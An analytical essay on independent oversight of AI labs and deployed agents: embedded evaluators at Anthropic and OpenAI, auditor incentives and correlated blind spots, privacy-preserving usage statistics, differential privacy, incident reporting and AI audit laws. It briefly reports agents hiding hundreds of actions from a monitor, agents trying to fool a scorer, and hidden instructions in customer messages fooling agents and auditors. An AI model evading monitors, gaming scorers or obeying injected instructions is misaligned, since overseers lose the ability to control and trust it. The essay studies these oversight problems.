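Anthropic has come fairly close to these conditions with one evaluator. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

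METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Withholding the architecture goes beyond the Forum's exceptions, unless Anthropic's own risk assessors can't see it either. This restriction also matters for monitoring, because METR would have to infer from the model's behaviour how much its written reasoning leaves out.

So far, only METR has this access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

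### OpenAI's four assessors

In an OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the company's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found flaws, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. The public received only a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI. The evaluators had agreed not to independently disclose anything OpenAI removed, so readers can't tell whether a missing passage would have helped attackers or only embarrassed the company.

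On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions with those of the assessors and the press.

| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developer, for agreed models and periods | Four months, with six people | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI authorises | Two public reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential information |
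| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, under a preliminary agreement | A first phase that covers the one run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models late in training | First phase | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
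| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | Continuing, with findings as the work progresses | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which Mother Jones quotes, that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. But METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run.

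OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides which ones Apollo can speak to.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose the retailer had an evaluator on these terms, and an employee admitted that her team marks Friday's flagged conversations as reviewed without reading them. The evaluator could publish this if the timestamps proved it or the retailer confirmed it. If the retailer refused to confirm it, the evaluator could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what the employee had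 said.

The right to report such limits is an important part of the agreement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". It is a clear improvement on the terms METR and Redwood accepted in the summer.

### What the critics said, and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the company would know about the contact before the employee could explain a problem. This restriction is probably the most damaging for a verifier, because such employees can point to problems that nobody thought to include in the scope.

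Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, was harsher, calling Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees, so he may have a grievance, but he also knew better than most how much the earlier investigators could see. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team.

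OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. The point about standards is partly fair, since Anthropic had said much the same in September. But the Forum had published its conditions two months before OpenAI signed, so OpenAI had a detailed text it could have used.

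ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed in September. thezvi points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He thinks people should welcome the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but still say plainly that the agreements don't meet the pledge.

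Two of the assessors appear to agree about the pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports that Apollo considers the terms too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, is quoted as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce said its access wasn't comparable to an employee's. The article doesn't say where its quotations come from, so I would treat its account with some caution. If it is accurate, Apollo's right to describe the limits on its access is already proving useful.

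METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each company reasonably worries that an evaluator could carry its secrets to the other. Banning evaluators from taking files off the premises would address much of that risk. It is less clear why protecting secrets requires a company to choose which of its employees an evaluator may hear from.

### Who pays, and who can withdraw access

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade a verifier's independence from the company it reviews on a scale of 0 to 3. A company that reviews itself gets 0, a second team under the same management gets 1, and an outside firm that the company engages and pays gets 2. A verifier gets 3 only if a third party, such as a regulator or an insurer, appoints and pays it, and it has access rights it can enforce. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI don't reach grade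 3, because the companies chose them.

METR took no payment for its part in the Hugging Face investigation, which removes one source of pressure. But it needed OpenAI's permission for each further visit, and an evaluator that can't work without access may be as reluctant to offend a company as one that needs its fees.

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture will test that rule. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. If that work includes deploying Anthropic's models, Accenture would have the kind of other business with Anthropic that the Forum wants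 to rule out. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

OpenAI's assessors also have commercial interests. Goodfire will use its own platform to help OpenAI's researchers make their models safer, which thezvi says looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might hope for another offer. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business that can make a profit while pursuing a stated mission. It offers a monitoring product, Watcher, and is assessing, among other claims, the claim that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert it. A finding that detection is weak could help Apollo sell monitoring.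 These interests could bias the assessments in different directions, and the best protection is for each assessor to publish enough evidence for others to check.

Conflicts of interest also affect the people who propose the rules. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which AIUC helps to fund. AIUC would gain if more companies thought audits were necessary. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani also signed the Forum's letter, as did Brundage. The letter's rules wouldn't restrict AIUC's funding of AVERI, because they cover ties between evaluators and the AI companies they assess. The funding doesn't seem to have biased Brundage's proposal towards AIUC's product, since *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for much deeper access than AIUC's certificate requires. It is still relevant when AIUC and AVERI agree that more auditing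 is needed.

### An insurer with its own money at stake

AIUC's founders say in their defence that they lose money if a certified agent causes losses, and the retailer example shows why that could matter. Suppose an audit puts the agent's loss rate at half its true level. The insurer would collect a premium of $561,600 a year but pay out $734,400 on average, losing $172,800. An auditor on a fixed fee would earn the same as if the audit had been accurate, at least until somebody discovered the mistake.

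This argument applies only to whoever bears the losses. A firm that arranged the policy for a 20 per cent commission would earn $112,320 whether or not the agent was safe, and nothing if it turned the retailer away. Mindgard says AIUC earns commission and doesn't carry the full risk, so a buyer should ask how much of each claim AIUC would itself pay.

Even an insurer that bears losses has a financial reason to care only about the ones it has to pay. If a policy has a $2 million limit, the insurer pays the same for a $50 million accident as for a $2 million one, so it has little financial reason to investigate what could make the accident that much worse. It also loses nothing when a customer believes an AI agent's false statement about her warranty and pays for her own repair.

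The insurer's incentive can also change after an accident. Before selling a policy, the insurer wants an accurate estimate of the risk. Once the retailer makes a claim, the insurer saves money if an investigator finds that the retailer broke a condition of the policy. An evaluator who answers to the insurer may therefore judge the retailer too harshly.

For ordinary insured losses, an insurer's financial stake still seems a better incentive than a fee from the company under audit, and the insurer could appoint and pay the auditor itself. But that stake is a poor substitute for a regulator where the victims can't claim or the loss could far exceed the policy's limit.

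### Auditors that make the same mistakes

An auditor with ideal incentives and full access still needs time to read the evidence. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier AI lab, and expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up. Apollo's six people have a combined total of about 3,800 working hours in four months, while reading the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack alone would have taken 65,000 hours.

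Evaluators therefore have to leave much of the reading to AI. The investigators of that attack left much of theirs to a model that had taken part in the attack.

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the word "substrate" for the technical parts an AI system depends on, such as its model, training data, tools, safeguards and hosting. Systems that share these parts tend to fail together. If a customer's message contains hidden instructions that fool the retailer's agent, the same instructions will probably fool an auditor built on the same model.

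Engineers found a similar problem long before AI agents. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance, even though they shared no code.

Suppose the monitor and the auditor each miss a share *p* of harmful conversations, and their misses have a correlation *r*, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then:

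chance that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The retailer's monitor misses 250 of 1,250 harmful conversations a month, so *p* is 0.2. Suppose an auditor runs a second AI reader over all the conversations, and it also misses 20 per cent of the harmful ones. It finds 1,000 harmful conversations regardless of how its misses correlate with the monitor's. The auditor estimates the monitor's sensitivity as the share of those 1,000 that the monitor had flagged.

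| Correlation *r* | Monitor's misses that the auditor finds | Conversations that both miss | Monitor's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 150 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 230 | 98% |
| 1 | 0 | 250 | 100% |

The monitor's true sensitivity is 80 per cent in every row. An auditor with the same blind spots misses most of what the monitor missed, so it reports that the monitor is nearly perfect. The insurer might have been better off without the audit, because it would have known that the monitor was unchecked.

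Adding more auditors of the same kind helps surprisingly little. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how many independent opinions *n* correlated auditors are worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

At a correlation of 0.5, nine auditors are worth 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8, independent ones. A hundred would be worth 1.98, and no number of auditors could reach 2.

Using different vendors' models lowers the correlation but doesn't remove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families counted as about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were grading AI-written text, so the figure may not apply to audits. For the highest grade, Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to share no learned component with the system, and suggest fixed checks that anyone can reproduce. The retailer's auditor could use a simple program to compare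 each refund with the written limit. Such a program can't share an AI model's blind spots, but it finds only the problems it was written to detect.

The effective number describes how much averaging reduces chance error, not how likely it is that every auditor misses the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander, crediting a critic named Toeda, show that two models can give the same results for pairs of auditors but different results for larger groups. With a miss rate of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.44, all nine auditors miss a fault about 4.6 per cent of the time in a model that assumes no auditor can find some faults, and 0.9 per cent of the time in one that assumes faults vary gradually in difficulty. Only tests with three or more auditors could show which model is more accurate.

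### Where the 5.9 per cent comes from

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, a conventional internal audit finds and reports only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle see. They chose the model's inputs rather than measuring them, and did not audit a real agent to get this figure.

In the model, an imaginary agent checks invoices. The agent and the AI auditor each miss 10 per cent of faults, and because they use the same family of AI models, 90 per cent of each one's misses have a shared cause. The auditor then catches 9.9 per cent of the faults that the agent missed. The internal team reports 60 per cent of what the auditor catches, which is 5.9 per cent of the faults that the agent missed.

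Varying the two main inputs within ranges that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider reasonable gives results from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The model also leaves out faults that the human auditors would find themselves, so it is of little use for judging how well a real internal audit team would do.

Comparing kinds of auditor is more useful than any one figure. This table shows the model's results for an attack that uses hidden instructions to suppress a warning.

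| Auditor | Share of missed faults that it catches | Share of those that it reports | Caught and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family | 9.9% | 60% | 5.9% |
| Outside firm, same model family | 9.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology | 85.9% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different technology | 85.9% | 90% | 77.3% |
| Auditor that a regulator appoints, different technology | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

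With these inputs, an internal team with different technology does almost six times as well as an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. The 85.9 per cent assumes, optimistically, that only 5 per cent of misses have a shared cause. If the auditor's technology is only as different as the models in the test of nine judges, the internal team's result falls to 30.6 per cent, still well above the outside firm's 8.9 per cent.

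The assumption about reporting matters more. If the internal team reported only 10 per cent of what it caught, its result would be 8.6 per cent, slightly worse than the outside firm's. An insurer should therefore look first at who controls the auditor if it suspects the retailer of hiding bad findings, and at the auditor's tools if it trusts the retailer to be honest.

The insurer should ask which model the auditor uses. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's technology no higher than 1 if the auditor won't disclose this, on the principle that "unknown is not independent".

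Embedded evaluators may find it hard to use a different model, because a company that worries about leaks is unlikely to send its transcripts to a rival's servers. It could instead run another developer's openly available model on its own computers. That model might be a weaker reader, but it could still find more of the harmful conversations that the monitor missed. A reader that missed 40 per cent of harmful conversations, independently of the retailer's monitor, would find 150 of the 250 that the monitor missed, while the stronger reader with a correlation of 0.9 would find 20.

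## What aggregation protects, and what it hides

Any model an auditor uses to read the retailer's conversations will process customers' addresses, debts and illnesses. A count of 3,000 flags contains none of these, which is a good reason to prefer it. But other parties have secrets too, and a count protects some secrets much better than others.

| Confidential material | Does the monthly count protect it? | What else would help |
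|---|---|---|
| Customers' personal data | Yes, if the group is large enough | Removing identifying details, or adding noise |
| The retailer's business secrets | No, because the count is about the retailer | A contract that limits what the insurer may do with it |
| The developer's models and methods | Yes, but nobody can check the monitor from the count | Review on the developer's premises |
| Dangerous content, such as a way round a safeguard | Yes, but a written summary might not | Redaction, or a few approved readers |

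Adding up a million conversations hides each customer but still exposes the retailer's own secrets, because an insurer wants figures about this particular company. A competitor that saw the monthly volume could estimate the retailer's sales. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI companies face the same problem, because usage data could reveal information about their customers to competitors.

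Developers also worry that outsiders with deep access could leak or steal a model. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, calls for secure testing facilities that allow thorough evaluation while protecting intellectual property. Aggregation can't replace these facilities, because an evaluator has to work with the model to test it.

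### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

Clio is a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use its model, Claude, without having staff read their conversations. If the retailer ran something similar, it would work like this:

1. An AI model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the customer wanted, leaving out private details. "I'm Dana at 14 Mill Lane, and the heater in my mother's sickroom keeps cutting out" becomes "reports a faulty heater".
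2. Software groups similar answers together.
3. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that could still identify someone. Anthropic's definition of private information covers small organisations too, such as a business with 15 employees.

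The retailer might see 1,340 conversations grouped under "Customers report heaters that switch off". In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94 per cent in the right broad category. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, the retailer's million conversations would cost about $490 a month.

Summaries like these can also reveal weaknesses in a monitor. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for concerning content, then compared the scores with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each group of conversations. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers were flagging harmless job applications and missing translations of sexually explicit text. An insurer could ask the retailer for the same comparison, but it would not reveal problems that both the scoring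 model and the monitor miss.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off two of the protections it built, the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, evidently because they get in the way. It can also trace results back to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff can see those results.

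### What outside researchers could learn

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each wrote its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and Anthropic ran the analysis. The researchers received only the grouped results, which Anthropic also published. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, misuse and accuracy, but couldn't block an unflattering finding.

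Staff checked every group description before sharing it, and withheld or altered those that described how users had got round Claude's safeguards. This affected less than 5 per cent of the groups and conversations in each study. Aggregation hadn't made these descriptions safe, because an attacker can use a working trick even if nobody knows who invented it.

The pilot also showed that mistakes in a summary are hard to find without the originals. Claude answers whatever question it gets, so a badly worded question produces misleading groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. If the retailer asks "What did the agent get wrong?", it should allow the answer "nothing", because otherwise it might report a million errors.

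The researchers tested their questions on a public set of conversations, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. Some questions that worked there failed on Claude's real traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it strongly suspected the wording had misled Claude. An insurer who saw only the final percentages would have had little chance of noticing such a problem.

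### Whether the privacy protections hold

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. They couldn't identify anyone, but they did link one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation but plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

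*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a different attack on a copy of Clio running on the researchers' own computers. They planted conversations designed to defeat the protections, then tried to infer a target's illness from the published summaries. The targets were invented patients, and the attacker already knew each one's age, gender and one symptom.

When the copy used Claude models, the attack named the right illness for 39 per cent of targets, compared with 22 per cent for guessing without the summaries. A more cautious version gave an answer for only 17 per cent of targets but was right every time. Each test used about 1,000 conversations. With 100,000, the cautious version worked on just 2 per cent of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. The main tests also left out Clio's final privacy check, which Annamalai and colleagues examined separately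 and found unreliable.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It announces the dates of a study only afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know the details in advance. Nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system, but the Imperial team's audit doesn't rule it out, because the team worked from the published results. The retailer's insurer could reduce the risk by keeping the summaries unpublished, because the attacker has to read them.

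Even simple totals can reveal figures that were deliberately left out. Suppose the retailer reports 3,000 flags, of which 2,400 were for false promises and 598 for rudeness, and omits the only other category because it is too small. Anyone can work out by subtraction that the missing category contains 2 flags. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its own data, but counts such a disclosure as a harm only if it exposes a person, a small group or an organisation.

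### Differential privacy and the retailer's flags

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on predicting an attacker's methods. Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be difficult to apply to Clio's detailed written descriptions. Six months later, *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presented a Google system similar to Clio with the guarantee built in, using differentially private methods to group conversations and pick out keywords. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google's use of this system on real conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana tool to make or edit images. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack on Clio, so he has an interest in showing that informal protections fail.

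To see what the guarantee means, take two copies of the retailer's records that are identical except that one leaves out everything Dana did. A method of publishing results is differentially private if, for every possible set of results:

probability with Dana's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The same must hold with the two copies swapped, and for every other customer. The privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), sets how strict the guarantee is, and smaller values are stricter. At ε = 1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 2.7. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Dana was in the records could be at most 73 per cent sure after seeing the results.

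For a count, the usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which makes small errors likely and large ones increasingly rare. The scale of the noise is the most that one customer can add to the count, divided by ε. If the retailer counts at most 50 conversations per customer and ε is 1, the scale is 50 and the standard deviation is √2 × 50, or about 71. The noise changes the count by no more than 150 in 95 per cent of cases.

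| What the retailer counts | True count | Published count, 95 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All flags | 3,000 | 2,850 to 3,150 |
| Flags that reviewers rated serious | 60 | −90 to 210 |
| Dangerous answers | 2 | −148 to 152 |

The noise hardly matters for the 3,000 flags, since the monitor's errors are much larger. But it makes the count of 2 almost useless, because someone who used the published figure to guess whether the agent had given two dangerous answers or none would be wrong 49 per cent of the time.

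Repeated reports weaken the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. Twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 give a regular customer only the protection of ε = 12 over the year. To keep the yearly total at 1, the retailer would need 12 times as much noise each month, with a standard deviation of about 850. An insurer could no longer tell whether flags had fallen from 3,000 to 2,500. It would do better with one figure a year, but would learn about any problem much later.

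The retailer could reduce the noise by counting customers instead of conversations. Each customer could then add at most 1 to the count, and the noise's standard deviation would fall to 1.4. The 60 serious flags would then be distinguishable from the noise, if they came from different people. But someone guessing whether two customers or none had received dangerous answers would still be wrong 18 per cent of the time, rising to 30 per cent for a guess between one and none.

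A better formula can't solve this, because a published figure that reliably showed whether one customer had received a dangerous answer would reveal something about that customer, which the privacy guarantee prevents. Minimum group sizes also hide rare cases, because they remove a group of two altogether. Both methods preserve information about the common failures that an insurer can already price, but remove most of the information about the rare failures that could ruin the insurer.

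Serious incidents therefore need a separate channel. The retailer could agree to send every answer that might have injured someone, and the relevant part of the conversation, to a named person at the insurer who must keep them confidential. This would expose two customers a month instead of a million, and the insurer would learn far more from those two conversations than from any count.

### What a model provider may tell an insurer

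An incident channel relies on the retailer to report its own failures, so the insurer would also like data from the model provider. Trout and colleagues want providers to share telemetry about individual policyholders, such as whether their content filters are on. Clio couldn't supply this. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that the tool analyses only broad patterns, never a specific customer's behaviour. Anthropic may share aggregates with outsiders, but each must represent a meaningful diversity of users.

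A provider could send account data by another route if its contract with the retailer allowed this. The simplest solution is for the retailer to sign an authorisation that names the insurer, lists the data and sets how long the sharing lasts. It should also specify whether the insurer may use the data to dispute a claim. The consent wouldn't be entirely voluntary if refusing meant a much higher premium, but the retailer would at least know what it had agreed to.

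The retailer can agree to share its own settings and volume of use, but whether it can agree on its customers' behalf to let the provider sort their conversations by topic for an insurer is less clear. Ansari notes that monitoring each request affects users' privacy more directly than overseeing a training run, and that the law in this area is less developed than the technology.

Anthropic has taken two approaches to consent in its research. For METR's study of coding, it took conversations only from consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Agreeing to that isn't obviously the same as agreeing to outside research, although METR saw only aggregates. In the terms for its interview studies, Anthropic says it may share what participants tell it with outside researchers or journalists, depending on the choices they make during the session. An insurer could rely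 more safely on the second kind of consent, because Anthropic tells participants who may receive their data.

### Contracts that leave no data behind

Some businesses have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing them. These contracts protect trade secrets and customers' data very well, since nobody can leak or demand a record that doesn't exist. They also leave the provider with nothing to analyse. Anthropic excludes certain trusted organisations with such contracts even from the Clio runs that look for abuse. Tamkin and colleagues' 2024 results and the 2026 pilot both left out business customers, so a reassuring finding from either wouldn't be evidence about the retailer's agent.

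If the contract permits it, an insurer could still receive counts that the provider makes as requests pass through, such as the number of blocked requests. But after an accident, investigators would have only the retailer's own logs. An insurer that covers a company with a zero-retention contract should therefore require the company to keep its own records.

AIUC argues that companies should keep records of what an agent did and shouldn't rely on its chain of thought. The records would include what the agent read and wrote, the tools it used, its permissions and any staff approvals. AIUC warns that stored reasoning can create privacy, security and legal risks, and may not show how the model reached its decision. Doing without the reasoning is sensible for a disputed refund, where the tool calls show what happened. But the Hugging Face investigation would have lost important evidence, because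 the agents' reasoning showed that they were trying to fool a scorer. Even AIUC's records would contain whatever customers typed, so the retailer would still need to restrict who can read them and delete them after a set time.

### When the deployer is small enough to recognise

Aggregates protect small businesses poorly. Suppose a provider tells an insurer that its 11 policyholders who sell garden supplies had 420 flags between them in March. One shop cancels its policy, and the April total is 180. If the other shops' counts haven't changed, the insurer knows the shop that left had about 240 flags in March, and could tell that shop's next insurer.

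Differential privacy can protect a whole business the way it protects a person, but it takes far more noise. Hiding whether the retailer's 3,000 flags are in a total would take noise with a standard deviation of about 4,200. That would be tolerable in a total of 120,000 flags from 40 similar retailers, but far too much in a total for 11 garden shops.

Anthropic thinks its summaries are very unlikely to reveal a company's private software, partly because the pilot used no data from business customers, but an insurer would need that data. Aggregation also can't hide a shop from an insurer that wants to set a price for that shop alone, so the shop has to rely on a contract that stops the insurer from passing the figures on.

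### Pooling incidents without exposing companies

Reports of rare incidents become more useful when many companies share them. Trout and colleagues point to aviation, where NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from across the industry and protects the people who make them. They say it has been highly effective at improving safety. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and they likewise want a non-regulatory body to run a voluntary database for AI. They suggest the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

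| Source of incident data | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public databases run by academics and non-profits | Broad trends | Biased towards what becomes public, with too little detail for pricing |
| A shared database run by insurers (proposed) | Claims and policyholders' data, including costs | Insurers tend to guard data that could give them an advantage |
| A voluntary, anonymous database at NIST (proposed) | Near misses, and reports from individual employees | Companies may hold back embarrassing cases |
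| Mandatory reports, as under the EU's AI Act | Severe incidents, whether or not the company wants to report them | Much of the data goes only to regulators |

Reports from individual employees could be especially valuable, because an employee may be glad to report a mistake that the company might choose not to report. An American proposal for an AI information-sharing centre seems to have stalled, and Trout and colleagues note that it would have covered only critical infrastructure.

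A pool needs standard categories, or nobody can tell whether two companies have reported the same fault. AIUC proposes seven, which are filled in here for an invented near miss at the retailer.

| Category | The retailer's report |
|---|---|
| Source of the failure | The model, and instructions that didn't mention electrical safety |
| Type of failure | The agent should have passed the question to a person |
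| Consequence | None, because the customer unplugged the heater |
| Detection | A complaint, nine days later |
| Configuration and provider | The model's version and the company that supplied it |
| Control that limited the loss | None |
| Correction | The agent now passes on safety questions, and a repeat test succeeded |

Nothing in this report identifies the customer, and an insurer could still use it to warn every other company with the same model. Trout and colleagues call anonymising such data an "eminently solvable engineering problem". For near misses like this one, they are probably right. If the house had burned down, a local newspaper might have named the family and the shop, and anyone could have matched the article to the report. The pool's staff could keep the full record and send members only the type of failure and the model's version.

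The model's version also identifies its developer, which may not want every insurer to know about a defect. But if a pool left out the version, insurers couldn't see that 50 companies had the same problem in one month, which is the warning they most need. Customers and small shops have a good claim to anonymity in such a pool, much stronger than that of a developer whose model thousands of businesses depend on.

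## What the law requires, and who answers when the evidence is wrong

A pool of incident reports depends on companies joining, either by choice or because a law makes them. Illinois and the European Union require developers of powerful models by law to show outsiders some evidence, and other governments have taken steps toward similar requirements. None of these rules requires the retailer to have its monitor checked. If a reported figure is wrong, older rules about contracts, accidents and professional advice determine who pays.

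### What each rule lets an outsider see

Illinois's governor signed its AI safety law in July 2026. Illinois is the third US state to regulate the largest developers, after California and New York, and the first to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

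The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes to comply. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't mention testing the model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but "materials" most naturally means documents. Staff also have a reason to be careful about what they tell the auditor, because the Act's ban on retaliation covers disclosures to officials and certain colleagues but not to the auditor.

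The auditor judges whether the developer complied with the law, including the requirement that developers follow their own published safety frameworks. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and state officials also receive a redacted copy.

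California passed two laws on 9 September 2026, and neither requires anyone to have an audit. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first, which gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. Companies may choose whether to hire one. The second, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with California law must register with the state. Registered auditors can't review systems they helped to build, or assign someone to an audit if that person worked on its subject for the client in the past 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

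Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. This would help an insurer a good deal, but the report goes to the client, so the insurer has to ask for it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Firms that only build on other companies' models, as the retailer does, are exempt. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists no section on audits. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers, can write further rules.

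The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents from the provider. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model through the ordinary interface or by deeper technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint experts to do the testing, who must be independent of every AI provider.

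The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each of the six companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the Accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies can therefore negotiate the details themselves, as OpenAI did with its assessors.

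| Rule | What outsiders get | Who examines it | Independence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Documents for the auditor; a summary and redacted report for the public | A third party that the developer hires | No financial interest either way; fee can't depend on the result |
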